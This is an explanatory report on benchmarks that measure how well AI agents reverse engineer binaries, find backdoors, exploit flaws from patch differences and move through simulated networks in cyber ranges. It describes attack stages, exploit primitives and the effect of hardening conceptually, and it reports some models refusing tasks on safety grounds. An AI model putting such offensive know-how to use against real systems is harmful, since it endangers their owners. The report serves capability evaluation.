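Sol had already nearly solved the network protocols and file formats, and almost all of Astra's lead comes from games and malware. In the games, the agent has to piece together conditions from different parts of a large program that also contains decoys, which have similar code but lead nowhere. The games are the only category where the best models still have much room to improve.

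Results depend heavily on both the model and how much it reasons. Sol solved 5.8% of the binaries at the medium reasoning setting and 55.8% at the maximum. Astra solved 72.2% at medium, using about a seventh of the tokens Sol used at maximum.

Astra's result with the public safeguards on is harder to interpret. Spence and colleagues report that it solved 82.3% of the 181 binaries for which it produced a gradable result. It often refused the rest on safety grounds, although the tasks do not involve exploits. It solved 57% of all the binaries. None of its runs on the games was gradable, so the 82.3% excludes the programs on which it does worst. Vals AI counts missing results as zero on its leaderboard, which avoids this problem but does not distinguish refusal from inability.

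The public runs also show what makes a binary hard for an agent. Stripping out the names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% and those of Sol and two Claude models by 10% to 15%, but did not lower Astra's. Compiler optimisation, a classic obstacle for people, hardly affected the four strongest models. The models differed most in how well they handled protection. On binaries compiled in the same way, it cut Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 objectives out of six and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's average fell by 0.10, although each objective cost about 50% more money to complete on protected binaries.

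Withholding the source code therefore delayed saturation only briefly. Opus 5.5 also reached 98.1% in four attempts. Spence and colleagues conclude that skill with source code does not yet reliably carry over to binaries, but these later results suggest that the two skills are closely related. On ExploitGym, which supplies the source code, Astra again leads Sol and Mythos 5.1, which are again almost level. Three models are too few to settle the question, but their results show no sign of a separate skill that only binary tests reveal.

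### Hidden backdoors and false alarms

SRE-Bench always contains something for the agent to find, but a defender who checks a downloaded program usually doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. Quesma built BinaryAudit around this problem. Working with a reverse-engineering specialist, Quesma added backdoors (hidden functions that let an attacker in) to open-source network programs and compiled the programs. Some binaries are clean, so the agent must decide whether a binary contains a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that holds it.

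In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 49% of what Quesma describes as relatively obvious backdoors. In one case, it located the right function and saw that it ran system commands, but decided that this was normal for the program. It never traced the commands to their source, an incoming network message. In one of the successes, a function name that had survived compilation helped Claude Opus 4.5. The name included "check debug header", but the function was running system commands, and the model called this very suspicious.

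False alarms were a bigger practical problem. In 28% of the checks on clean binaries, the models reported a backdoor or other issue that was not there. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a server would execute the text of one of its settings as a command. The source code shows that the server reads the setting as a number and never executes it.

The top score on Quesma's leaderboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, is still 49%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro now shares. The leading models date from early 2026 or before, so the figure is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. It may also depend heavily on settings. GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% of the backdoors at its standard setting and 46% at its highest, where it raised no false alarms.

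Even a modest false-alarm rate would make such a tool useless for routine checks. Suppose one program in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and an agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores (49% detection and 17% false alarms) checks 100,000 programs. It would find 49 of the 100 backdoors and wrongly flag about 17,000 clean programs, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real. Quesma wants a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. A test with 33 tasks is too small to show that a model achieves this, even if the model raises no false alarms. To be 95% sure, a tester would have to run the model on about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm.

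SRE-Bench's pass@4 scores have a related weakness, because an agent gets credit if any of its four answers is correct. Astra gave both correct and incorrect answers for 69 of the 262 binaries. An analyst with no answer key would have to work out which were correct, and Spence and colleagues did not test whether Astra can do this.

### Size, unclear goals and use

None of these tests uses the largest real programs, which can have millions of lines. SRE-Bench's programs are far larger than those in earlier tests, but Spence and colleagues acknowledge that they are small by that standard. Astra's near-perfect score does not show how well it would perform on a program a hundred times as long, where deciding what to read is a larger part of the work.

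The tests also tell the agent what to look for, and small changes in the instructions affect the scores. When Spence and colleagues added one sentence explaining how the grader judges the malware clean-up, Opus 5.5's single-attempt rate over all 262 binaries rose from 76.3% to 82.1%, so some of its earlier failures came from misunderstanding the task rather than the program. The firmware group, which has just six binaries, comes closest to an open-ended investigation because the agent is told only to take control of the device and must work out the steps itself.

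Spence and colleagues left out exploit development so that a failure to write an exploit would not be mistaken for a failure to understand the program. In practice, the two skills are connected. For example, Irregular reports that Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date phone by reverse engineering one of its system components.

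## Can agents exploit flaws without seeing the source code?

Agents can exploit flaws without seeing the source code, but most attempts fail. The main evidence comes from CyberBinGym, which Wijayadi and colleagues published in November 2026. It gives agents two stripped versions of a program, one from before a security patch and one from after, and the agents try to break into a running copy of the old version. SRE-Bench leaves out exploits, so its scores don't measure this ability.

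### Why a patch can give the flaw away

If the makers of the badge program fix it by rejecting any name longer than 32 letters and send customers a new binary, anyone who has both versions can pair up their functions and discard the pairs that match. One pair remains, and only the new version of that function compares a number with 32. From that comparison, an analyst can learn which function was unsafe, which value matters and what limit is missing from the old version, which customers who put off the update are still running.

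David Brumley, later a co-author of ExploitBench, showed with colleagues in 2008 that software could sometimes generate an exploit automatically from the unpatched and patched versions of a program. Otherwise, writing such exploits remained slow work for specialists. Attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant examined in 2020, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. AI agents are now shortening that delay. Google's threat analysts report that attackers used language models in September 2026 to reverse engineer patches for PaperCut, a print-management product, according to Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits*. The attackers then built working attacks from those patches, the analysts say.

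Unlike the badge example, real updates mix security fixes with other changes. In the median CyberBinGym task, the source code of the two versions differs by 1,003 lines across about 30 files. In the largest, it differs by more than a million lines. The agent sees only the compiled result and has to work out which changes fixed a security flaw.

### Building tasks that don't reveal the answer

The flaws come from CyberGym and related collections, which draw on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds automatically generated inputs to open-source programs to find ones that make them fail. OSS-Fuzz compiles the programs with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program when a memory error occurs and report what went wrong. A badge program compiled this way would halt at the copying step and report that it had written past the end of a 32-letter space.

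Stripping the names from a binary built with sanitizers would leave the sanitizers' checks in place, and their messages would show an agent where the flaw is. The checks also hinder exploits by stopping the program before an attacker can use the error. Wijayadi and colleagues therefore recompiled the old and new versions without sanitizers, using comparable settings for both. They kept sanitizers only in the hidden copies used for grading, and removed crash reports, build logs and sample inputs from the task files.

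The 100 selected tasks cover 53 projects, including image and document software, network programs, compression tools and encryption libraries. The median binary has 2,794 functions. Wijayadi and colleagues rated each task's complexity by how deep in the program the flaw lies, how hard it is to build an input that triggers it, how visible the crash is, how complicated the binary is and how much the patch changed. They rated 20 tasks low, 40 medium and 40 high.

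### What the two checks establish

CyberBinGym checks for crashes and exploits independently. The crash check requires a failure that occurs only in the old version, and the exploit check requires the agent to take a flag by exploiting the running service. Codex exploited 20 tasks but passed the crash check on only 18 of them.

Neither check guarantees that the agent used the flaw the task is based on. Wijayadi and colleagues acknowledge that the crash check depends on how the two versions exit and doesn't identify the flaw. With a thousand changed lines between the versions, an input could crash the old one through another mistake that the update also fixed. The exploit check deliberately accepts any flaw in the program, whereas ExploitGym rejects flags obtained through an unintended flaw. CyberBinGym's exploit score is therefore best read as the number of programs an agent broke into.

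The three agents are commercial coding tools, each running a model from the same company:

| Agent and model | Flaws triggered | Exploits completed | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | $28.11 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 | $14.90 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 | $38.34 | 5.8 hours |

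Claude cost the least per task, but Codex cost less per program it broke into, at about $141 compared with about $248 for Claude, including failed attempts. Kimi cost over $3,800 in total and didn't complete an exploit.

Codex and Claude would have scored nearly the same on a test that only checked whether they could crash the target, but Codex exploited 20 tasks and Claude exploited six. Both solved four of the same tasks, so they exploited 22 different tasks between them.

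### From a crash to control

To take control of the badge program, an attacker needs the overlong name to do something more predictable than crash it. The extra letters must reach data that the program will use again, arrive unchanged and leave the program running long enough to use them. If only unused padding lies beyond the space for the name, the flaw may never do more than cause a crash.

A primitive is a dependable ability, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. Wijayadi and colleagues describe exploitation as a sequence of triggering the flaw, corrupting memory, gaining a controlled primitive and reaching the attacker's goal. Most failures came in the later steps. On the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited, Codex got no further than a crash on two, Claude on 13 and Kimi on 17.

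One of these tasks uses Apache Arrow, a library for handling data tables. All three agents produced the same kind of crash. Claude concluded that the flaw would only let an attacker read memory, and Kimi concluded that its overwrite could not reach anything useful. Codex kept changing the input until it had a limited overwrite, followed the damaged data to the point where the program used it again, and got the flag. Claude similarly turned a flaw in the encryption program GnuPG that at first only allowed reading memory into one that allowed writing to it.

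In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama gave two agents 28 binary exploitation puzzles from CTF competitions held after the models' training data ended. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts per puzzle. Experienced specialists then read the logs of the failed runs to find the last stage each run had completed.

| Stage reached, out of 28 puzzles | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3 |
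|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Learned an address in the running program | 15 | 18 |
| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Retrieved the flag | 11 | 16 |

The biggest drop comes at the stage where agents must find memory addresses. Operating systems load a program's code and data at different places in memory each time it runs, a protection called address randomisation, so an attacker who can redirect the program still has to know where to send it. In one puzzle, Codex could redirect the program before it knew any addresses, and the attack crashed.

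Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that randomisation remains an effective barrier even when agents have more time. Their follow-up runs only partly support that conclusion. With twice the time, Claude Code solved 16 puzzles instead of 11 and Codex solved 23 instead of 16, which means that many of the agents that seemed stuck had run out of time. Letting agents read the logs of their own failed attempts also raised the success rate per attempt from 2% to 26% on eight of the hardest puzzles.

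### How much the patched version helps

Wijayadi and colleagues measured the value of the patch by running Codex on 20 tasks with and without the new version of the program. With both versions, Codex triggered 18 flaws and exploited five. With only the old version, it triggered 11 and exploited two, and the average cost rose from $31 to $37.

The patched version clearly helped Codex trigger flaws. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 18 tasks against 11 only about one time in 65. The evidence that it helped with exploits is much weaker. The headline rates of 25% and 10% represent five tasks against two, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

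The logs are further evidence that the patch matters for exploits too. In 17 of the 26 successful runs in the main test, the differences between the versions pointed directly to the flaw the agent exploited. In seven others, they influenced the search in some other way. In four of those, Codex judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a better one. GPT-5.6 classified the runs by reading the logs, and most of the runs were its own, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain.

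A written description of the flaw adds little once an agent has both the unpatched and patched versions. On 50 tasks, Codex produced 12 exploits without a description and 10 with one, while Kimi's count rose from zero to one. Working out what the patch had fixed was therefore not Codex's main difficulty.

David and Gervais (2026) tested that earlier step by itself in *Patch2Vuln*, using real updates for Ubuntu Linux. They collected 20 security updates and five control updates that had no security fix in the programs examined. A comparison tool listed the functions that had changed, and a ranking program chose the most suspicious ones. An agent with GPT-5.5 then read the decompiled code and explained what the update had fixed. The agent had no access to the internet or to an advisory, and it did not write exploits.

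The agent located a relevant fix in ten of the 20 security updates and gave an acceptable cause for 11. In seven of the ten failures, it never received the right function, usually because the comparison or ranking had missed it. The agent therefore located the fix in ten of the 13 cases in which it received the right function. CyberBinGym's agents could choose their own tools and try again when a comparison missed something, which may partly explain their higher success rate.

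The agent also correctly reported no flaw in any of the five controls. Two were easy because the old and new programs were identical, but the other three contained between 20 and 727 changed functions. However, the agent's caution hurt its results on the archive library libarchive, where it found the right functions and still answered "unknown" when asked for the cause.

David and Gervais let the agent test its explanations by running the unpatched and patched versions on a limited set of inputs. It found differences in behaviour for two updates, both to the network tool tcpdump, and no crashes. On the XML library Expat, the agent correctly identified the location and cause of the flaw, but none of 41 test inputs made the two versions behave differently.

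### Reasoning and repeated attempts

With reasoning switched off, Codex triggered six of 20 flaws and exploited none. At the maximum reasoning setting, it triggered 18 and exploited five. Technical problems with tools account for part of the gap. Spending also differed, with the average cost per attempt rising from $2.33 to $31.42, enough for 13 attempts without reasoning.

Repeated attempts more than doubled the exploit rate on a set of 20 tasks. They also raised the share of flaws triggered from 68.3% with one attempt to 90.0% with three. The second attempt raised both rates more than the third did.

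### What hardening prevents

Compilers and operating systems offer protections that make memory errors harder to exploit without removing the errors. Wijayadi and colleagues left these protections out of the main test, then rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited and ran it again. The hardened versions had:

- stack canaries, which are secret values placed beside sensitive data so that the program can notice an overwrite and stop
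- code that the system can load at a random address
- a read-only table of the addresses of library functions
- a stack, the memory for temporary data, from which code cannot run
- extra length checks in common copying functions

In a hardened badge program, a canary would lie beyond the space for the name. The 500-letter file would overwrite it, and the program would shut down. The file would still count as a PoC, but the attacker would have gained nothing. Codex's results follow this pattern, as it still triggered 15 of the 20 flaws but completed only two exploits.

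The fall from 20 exploited programs to two exaggerates the effect of hardening. Wijayadi and colleagues chose the programs because Codex had already succeeded on them, and some of those successes were lucky. In the repeated runs on 20 tasks, when Codex had succeeded once on a task, another run succeeded two times in seven on average. As a rough estimate, Codex would therefore have exploited about six of the 20 programs again even without hardening. A fair estimate of the effect would require several new runs on both versions of each program.

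Both surviving exploits altered data that the protections do not guard and reused code already in the program. One relied on memory addresses printed in the program's error messages, which another installation might not reveal. The other connected repeatedly until its guess about an address was right, and a real service might detect or limit those connections.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ExploitGym, where agents have the source code:

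| Test and model | Exploits without protections | Exploits in a new run with protections |
|---|---|---|
| CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| ExploitGym, ordinary programs, GPT-5.5 | 71 | 10 (14%) |
| ExploitGym, ordinary programs, Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 25 (23%) |

They too repeated only the tasks that had succeeded before, so their figures also overstate the effect. The protections also differ between the tests. Even so, hardening stopped most exploits in both tests, with and without source code, and the stronger of the two ExploitGym models kept more of its exploits. Mythos Preview did better still on Chrome's V8 engine, where 17 of its 38 exploits still worked.

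### Why complex tasks had more exploits

Codex exploited 15% of the tasks rated low or medium and 27.5% of those rated high. Claude exploited none of the low-rated tasks and 10% of the high-rated ones. Triggering the flaw was slightly harder in the higher-rated tasks, as the ratings would suggest, with Codex's success rate at this step falling from 95% to 85%.

The ratings measure how hard a flaw is to find and trigger, but the agent must then exploit it. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that a larger program may give an attacker more to work with once the agent has corrupted the program's memory. The scoring rules may also help explain this, since any flaw counts. A patch that changes many files adds to a task's complexity rating, and a large patch is likely to fix several flaws at once, so the agent may have more than one flaw to exploit.

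There may also be nothing to explain. If complexity had no effect, a gap as large as Codex's would appear by chance about one time in ten. The type of memory error made a larger difference:

| Type of error | Share of flaws disclosed in 2021–2025 | Tasks | Triggered by Codex | Exploited by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside a memory area | 68.0% | 40 | 37 | 4 |
| Use of memory already released | 15.2% | 20 | 18 | 6 |
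| Use of an invalid address | 12.3% | 15 | 13 | 8 |
| Faulty release of memory | 1.7% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Use of memory before it has a value | 1.0% | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Data treated as the wrong type | 1.7% | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The flaw in the badge program is of the type in the first row, which is the most common and which Codex rarely exploited. Wijayadi and colleagues included extra tasks of the rarer types, which could have distorted the overall score, but weighting Codex's results by the shares in the second column only lowers its exploit rate from 20% to about 18%.

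### Stronger models

By the time the CyberBinGym paper came out, other models had overtaken the ones it tested. GPT-6 Astra, which is well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 on ExploitGym, had already been released. On the easy tasks in FrontierCyber, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14% and Astra scored 63%.

Newer models have also improved at finding flaws in binaries. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave agents 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, with no patched version and no hint about where to look. An agent had to crash the system and explain why. With the same output token limit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 distinct flaws, Claude Opus 5 found 56 and Kimi K3 found 15. Across all the experiments, 146 of the flaws still crashed a version of Windows released nine months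 after the one tested.

GPT-6 Sol also made better use of long runs. It found 43 of its 116 flaws in the last third of its token budget, while xAI's Grok 4.7 found one of its 25 in that period. A newer model would therefore probably beat CyberBinGym's 20%, but we can't tell from these results by how much. Kim and colleagues did not ask for working exploits, and models with similar crash scores can differ widely on exploits, as Codex and Claude did.

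### Comparing source and binary directly

A fair test of how much source code helps agents exploit flaws would use the same flaws in the same compiled programs, with and without the source code. The model, its software, the budget, the protections, the hints and the scoring rules would stay the same. Several studies come close to this, but each changes something besides access to the source code.

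The best comparison for exploits comes from 41 flaws that appear in both CyberBinGym and ExploitGym. ExploitGym's agents, which had source code, captured flags on 18 of them. CyberBinGym's three agents, working without it, together exploited nine, all among those 18. ExploitGym also supplies a description of the flaw, a crashing input and a record of the crash, while CyberBinGym supplies the patched program, and the environments and scoring differ. Because of these differences, Wijayadi and colleagues do not attribute the gap to source code alone.

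Some of the extra hints seem less important than the source code. Ten flaws were exploited in ExploitGym but not by Codex in CyberBinGym. Codex had found a valid crash for nine of them, and descriptions had not helped it in the separate test on 50 tasks. It often didn't understand how the program arranged and reused its data, which is much easier to see in source code. In two cases, though, the successful ExploitGym run used a different flaw from the one behind Codex's crash, so luck in the search mattered too.

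Anthropic's study of patches, which The Decoder describes, found a smaller gap. Given source-code patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of 18 flaws and exploited eight. Given Windows kernel binaries, it triggered 18 of 21 and turned eight into exploits that gave full control of the machine. The targets and goals differ, and in the Windows runs the model had function names published by Microsoft, decompiled code, a list of the changed functions and Microsoft's description of each flaw. The result shows that a strong model can work without source code when other information replaces much of it.

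When Kim and colleagues removed function names and other symbols but kept the rest of the setup the same, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws (uncertainty range 4% to 54%). The drop came entirely from file-system drivers. Removing the disassembler and decompiler cut the number of flaws found by 67%. In SRE-Bench, however, removing names did not lower Astra's score, so how much names help may depend on the program, the task and the model.

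A comparison in *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using matched flaws, but it covers only finding them, not exploiting them. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 searched for the same 20 flaws in source code and in stripped binaries, with extra written guidance for each. It found five in each search, but only two of them were the same. The guidance for binaries focused on the type of error in the test, while the guidance for source code was more general. Without any guidance, the agent found seven in the source code. The programs had been compiled without optimisation, which makes a binary easier to follow.

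Better software around the model mattered more than access to source code in that test. Zheng and colleagues built a system that traces how outside input moves through a binary and then has GPT-5.4 examine each path. It found 18 of the 20 flaws without source code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports a similar advantage on Windows programs, where a specialised agent produced confirmed crashes in 67.5% of cases and standard coding agents produced none.

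A properly matched test of exploits is affordable. Distinguishing a true exploit rate of 20% from one of 30% would take about 300 independent runs with source code and 300 without. At CyberBinGym's average cost for Codex, those runs would total about $17,000, less than a third of what Kim and colleagues spent on model use.

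## How do cyber ranges test a whole attack?

Exploiting one program usually gives an attacker access to one machine, but what the attacker wants is often on another. A cyber range tests whether an agent can get from the first machine to the rest of a simulated network. Much of the evidence comes from two ranges that AISI uses, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. AgentCyberRange and Irregular's CyScenarioBench test similar skills in different ways.

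### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose the organisers of the badge conference have a public registration website, an office network and a finance server that stores guests' payment records. An outsider who wants those records can't connect to the finance server, because it accepts connections only from certain office computers. The attacker has to get there in stages:

| Stage | What happens at the conference company | What a range builder could plant |
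|---|---|---|
| Exploring | The attacker finds the registration website and sees that it runs old software | One weak service among several sound ones |
| First foothold | A flaw in the old software lets the attacker run commands on the web server | Software with a known flaw |
| Stolen credentials | A settings file on the web server contains a password | A password left where staff often leave one |
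| Moving between machines | An office administrator uses the same password, so it opens a computer that can reach the finance server | A reused password, and network rules that make this computer the way through |
| Reaching the goal | The attacker copies the payment records | A file or flag on the last machine |

The stages often repeat. Each new machine lets the attacker see part of the network that was invisible from outside, so the attacker has to explore again. The attacker may also need higher privileges on a machine to read its passwords.

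*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a paper from the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, describes a test that divides an intrusion into seven stages and scores how far a model gets. Each model attacks the network both with and without login credentials. A model that does well only with credentials probably has trouble getting in, while one that fails either way has trouble with the later stages.

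### Building a range

The computers in a range are usually virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers running on a real one, or containers like those in CyberBinGym. Virtual networks connect them, and the builders decide which machines can reach each other. Because the machines and networks are software, evaluators can restore them after each run so the next agent starts from the same point.

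The builders then plant weaknesses that lead from one machine to the next, such as the outdated software and reused passwords in AISI's ranges. SpecterOps, a US security company, designed and built the ranges for AISI's first study. The company says in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that its scenarios use attack paths from its work for real clients. That page is advertising, but such paths are a reasonable starting point for a realistic test, since each one presumably worked on a real network at least once.

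The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The agent starts with an objective and access to the network, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or get in from outside. It must explore the network and complete a chain of 32 steps to take over all of it.

Dividing the path into steps lets evaluators measure partial progress. AISI records how many steps each run completes and marks the most important ones as milestones. AgentCyberRange uses marker files on each machine. Some markers require only an ordinary account and others require administrator rights, so the grader can tell partial control of a machine from full control.

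### Why a long chain is hard to finish

If an agent completes each step with probability p, independently of the others and without a second chance, it finishes a chain of n steps with probability

pⁿ.

An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps would finish about 19% of its runs (0.95³² ≈ 0.19) and complete about 15 steps on average. To finish 90% of its runs, it would have to succeed at 99.7% of the steps it tried.

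Real agents don't fit this model exactly, mainly because they can retry. If the agent had a second, independent chance at every step, its success rate per step would rise from 95% to 99.75%, and it would finish about 92% of its runs. In practice, retries help less than that. An agent that has misunderstood the network is likely to make the same mistake again, and every attempt uses some of its token budget. A mistake can also make later steps harder, for example by crashing a service the agent needs.

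The steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent always succeeded at 31 steps but failed the remaining one four times out of five, it would finish 20% of its runs, almost the same share as before. If that harder step were the twentieth, the agent would complete between 21 and 22 steps on average instead of 15.

The first results for Claude Mythos Preview look more like this second case. The model completed three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so it averaged about 18 steps in the other seven. If all steps were equally hard and the agent couldn't retry them, an agent that completed 30% of its runs would average only about 12 steps in the others. Ten runs are too few for a precise comparison, but Mythos Preview seems to have handled the early steps fairly reliably and failed at harder ones later.

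AISI's time estimates also suggest that the later steps are harder. In its first study, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole range and about six hours for those 22 steps. The expert would average about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes on each of the last ten.

AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to about 20 hours, the figure used in its April and July 2026 posts, but does not explain the change. Both figures are estimates, so the length in "a 20-hour attack" is approximate.

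### Larger budgets and newer models

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each new generation did better than the last with the same token budget. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

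Larger token budgets also helped. Progress was roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and Folkerts and colleagues saw no sign of the gains levelling off. An attacker needs only money, not technical skill, to raise the token limit. AISI later put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6.

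Opus 4.6 shows how the relationship works. AISI reported in April that it completed 16 steps on average with a limit of 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. As a rough formula,

average steps ≈ 9.8 + 6 × log₁₀(tokens / 10 million).

Doubling the budget from 10 million to 20 million tokens would add just under two steps. If the same trend continued to step 32, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 50 billion tokens, costing about $40,000. This is only an illustration, because the study tested much smaller budgets and an agent may meet a step that it can't do however many tokens it uses.

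Mythos Preview, which came out about two months after Opus 4.6, was the first model to complete the range, finishing three of its ten runs within 100 million tokens. That is a much larger improvement than Opus 4.6 would have gained from a moderate increase in its token budget. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit and would probably have done better with more tokens.

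Results then improved quickly:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July | 8 of 10 | Never |

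The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported two of ten runs, based on AISI's first announcement. The one-run difference doesn't change the comparison with the first version of Mythos Preview.

The two rows for Mythos Preview cover versions of the same model from different points in its development. AISI points out that a later version can change estimates of what the best models can do, even without the release of a new model. Reports should therefore give the model's version as well as its name with each score.

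Opus 5's eight successes in ten runs are the most in these results, but AISI called its performance on The Last Ones comparable to that of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. That is reasonable, since the difference between eight successes and six could easily be luck. The range is also close to saturation, so a model that finished all ten runs would look only slightly better than Opus 5, even if it were much more capable.

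### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. It has only seven steps, but it has been harder for models to finish than The Last Ones. In the first study, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of the range that consist of ordinary computers. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A test can't measure how well an agent attacks industrial equipment if the agent never reaches it.

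The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May, and no other model had done so by July. Opus 5 captured three of the range's five flags in its best attempts, according to AISI results that Anthropic published in the system card. On average, it completed fewer steps than Mythos Preview but more than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

The order of the models is surprising, because Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and is one of the strongest models at writing exploits. Chance may explain part of it. Differences in how well the models plan or persist could also matter, but the published results aren't detailed enough to tell. AISI draws no strong conclusion from Cooling Tower about Opus 5's ability to attack industrial systems.

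### What step counts reveal

Before April 2026, every model had failed The Last Ones in every run, so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero for both GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. The step counts showed steady improvement over those 18 months, so evaluators could see that a full solve was getting closer.

Step counts can also show where an agent stops. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found that it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. Its final result was similar to that of Opus 4.5, but the final score alone would not show how well it did in the first third of the attack.

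AISI could not tell from the step counts why GLM-5.2 stalled. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of its plan after a long run. Better agent software could fix the planning problem, but a lack of skill would probably require a better model. To tell which problem occurred, evaluators have to read the logs or start some runs at the step where the agent usually stops.

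Models can also rank differently by their best run than by their average run. AISI tested Opus 5 on Doing Life, a newer range with 23 steps that resembles The Last Ones but has basic defences. In its best run, Opus 5 reached step 22, further than any model before it, while the best runs of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview ended at step 21. But on average, Opus 5 completed fewer steps than either of them. All three models failed to finish the range, so they would have received the same pass-or-fail score.

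Step counts treat all steps as equal, which is a weakness. On The Last Ones, gaining two steps near the end is worth more than gaining two at the beginning, because the later steps take an expert about three times as long.

### AgentCyberRange, an open alternative

Outside researchers can't repeat AISI's tests, because the ranges are not public. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University therefore released their eight ranges and the software that runs them. This lets others check the results and test new models, but the ranges and their solutions may also end up in the training data of future models. This is less of a problem for The Last Ones, but readers have to rely on AISI's account of what it contains.

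In AgentCyberRange, unlike in The Last Ones, the agent has to break into the first machine itself. Each of the eight ranges has 15 to 23 machines, but only three to six are on the path to the goal. In total, 113 of the 156 machines are off that path. Some machines also restart during the test, so an agent that has broken in needs a way to get back in.

Codex with GPT-5.5 scored an average of 31.7% over three runs. Liu and colleagues label this average "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but pass@3 usually means the share of targets solved in at least one of three runs, which was 43.9%. Judging by the percentages, the agent solved 13 of 41 targets in an average run and 18 at least once. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 came second with an average of 15.0%, excluding 12 attempts that it refused on safety grounds. The other four agents scored between 5.7% and 13.0%.

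These scores come from runs limited to 500 steps and two hours. Codex used 85 minutes on average, so the time limit may have cut some runs short. The 31.7% here can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's three full solves of The Last Ones, because AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens and scored runs differently.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much hints help. A map of the network made little difference for several agents. More concrete hints, such as the names of known flaws or the location of leaked passwords, raised Codex's score to 46.3%. Even with these hints, Codex failed on more than half of the targets. It had trouble both finding the weaknesses and using them in the right order.

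In one of its better runs, Codex broke into a reporting tool, gained administrator rights on that machine and found a password for a website in another part of the network. From there, it took over the website's machine, entered a third part of the network and read protected files on a server. It did not find the credentials it needed for the last machine, and the run ended short of the goal. This run would get the same pass-or-fail score as one that never got past the reporting tool.

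Agents in the failed runs often stopped looking once they controlled a machine. In one range, the path started at an internal wiki. The agent had to recover a password from it, search the wiki for the login to a source code repository, and find a new flaw in a program by reading that code. The agents broke into the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the path. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, failed for the same reason.

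Agents also spent many steps on machines that had no weakness. An experienced tester would use clues such as exposed services and likely contents to decide which machines to try first. This skill hardly matters in a test with a single target, but becomes more important as the number of machines with no weakness grows.

Results varied a lot between runs. In one attempt on a vulnerable messaging service, GPT-5.5 used a standard attack tool and failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. The model had the necessary skill in both runs but chose the wrong approach in the first.

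### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* puts more weight on decisions than on the number of steps. To build a scenario, Irregular's researchers study a real incident, identify the choices and constraints the attackers faced, and turn them into an attack tree. They then build a new environment around the tree, so that a model can't solve the scenario by remembering the incident.

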